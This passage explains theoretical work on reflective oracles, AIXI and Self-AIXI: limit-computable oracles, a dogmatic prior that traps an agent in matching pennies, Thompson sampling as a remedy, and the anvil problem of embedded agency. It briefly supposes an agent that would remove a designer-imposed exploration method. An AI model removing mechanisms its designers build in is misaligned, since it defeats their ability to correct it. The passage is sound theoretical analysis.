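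Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm that guesses the answers to the first k questions, to a precision of 2^-k, and runs the machines involved for k steps to look for contradictions. If it finds none, it moves on to k + 1, and if it can't extend its guesses, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Each set of guesses has only finitely many extensions, so every answer eventually settles. The agents that use this oracle are therefore limit-computable, unlike AIXI. But no algorithm can compute a reflective oracle exactly, so anyone running these agents would have to approximate them.

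### Bad priors and self-prediction

A reasoner with the truth among its hypotheses can still fail to discover it. Leike shows in his thesis that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. One example, which he calls a dogmatic prior, makes an agent nearly certain that departing from a particular policy will leave it with no reward forever.

Leike and colleagues put two such agents in a game of matching pennies. Each agent shows one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and otherwise the second wins. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads and wins a third of the rounds, although it could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Suppose the second agent believes that departing from always showing heads has a 99% chance of ending all reward and a 1% chance of letting it win every round. Its expected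 reward per round is then 0.01 if it departs and about 0.33 if it stays. It therefore keeps showing heads and never gets the evidence that would change its beliefs.

One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. The agent will sometimes act on the 1% hypothesis and learn from the result. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use this method, the probability that each is playing close to its best response approaches 1, even if none of them knows the game at first. But the dogmatic agent would not choose Thompson sampling, because under its own prior the method would almost certainly lead to disaster. A designer would have to build it in and stop the agent from removing it.

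*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends these results and fills some gaps in them. It also applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its future actions from a mixture of possible policies, rather than planning them all, and chooses the next action that looks best given those predictions. The 2023 argument for its success assumed that the agent's actual policy was in the mixture, but gave no class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the policies that a reflective oracle makes computable. The argument also needs a technical assumption about actions the agent doesn't take, and nobody has shown that this assumption holds for any class of policies.

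The results about games require all players to use the same oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues doubt that separate players would. Several different sets of oracle answers can each be consistent, so players with different oracles could make incompatible predictions about each other. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

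*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI models itself but does not consider itself part of its environment. One consequence of this separation, which critics of AIXI call the anvil problem, is that AIXI has no hypothesis in which dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it would stop it from choosing actions. We could punish it for going near anvils, but it would learn only that anvils lead to punishment. Self-AIXI's theory also assumes that the same formula will choose its actions forever, whatever happens to its hardware. With a reflective oracle, the theory can describe an agent that considers building a second machine with its own prior, but not one that considers replacing the prior it already has.
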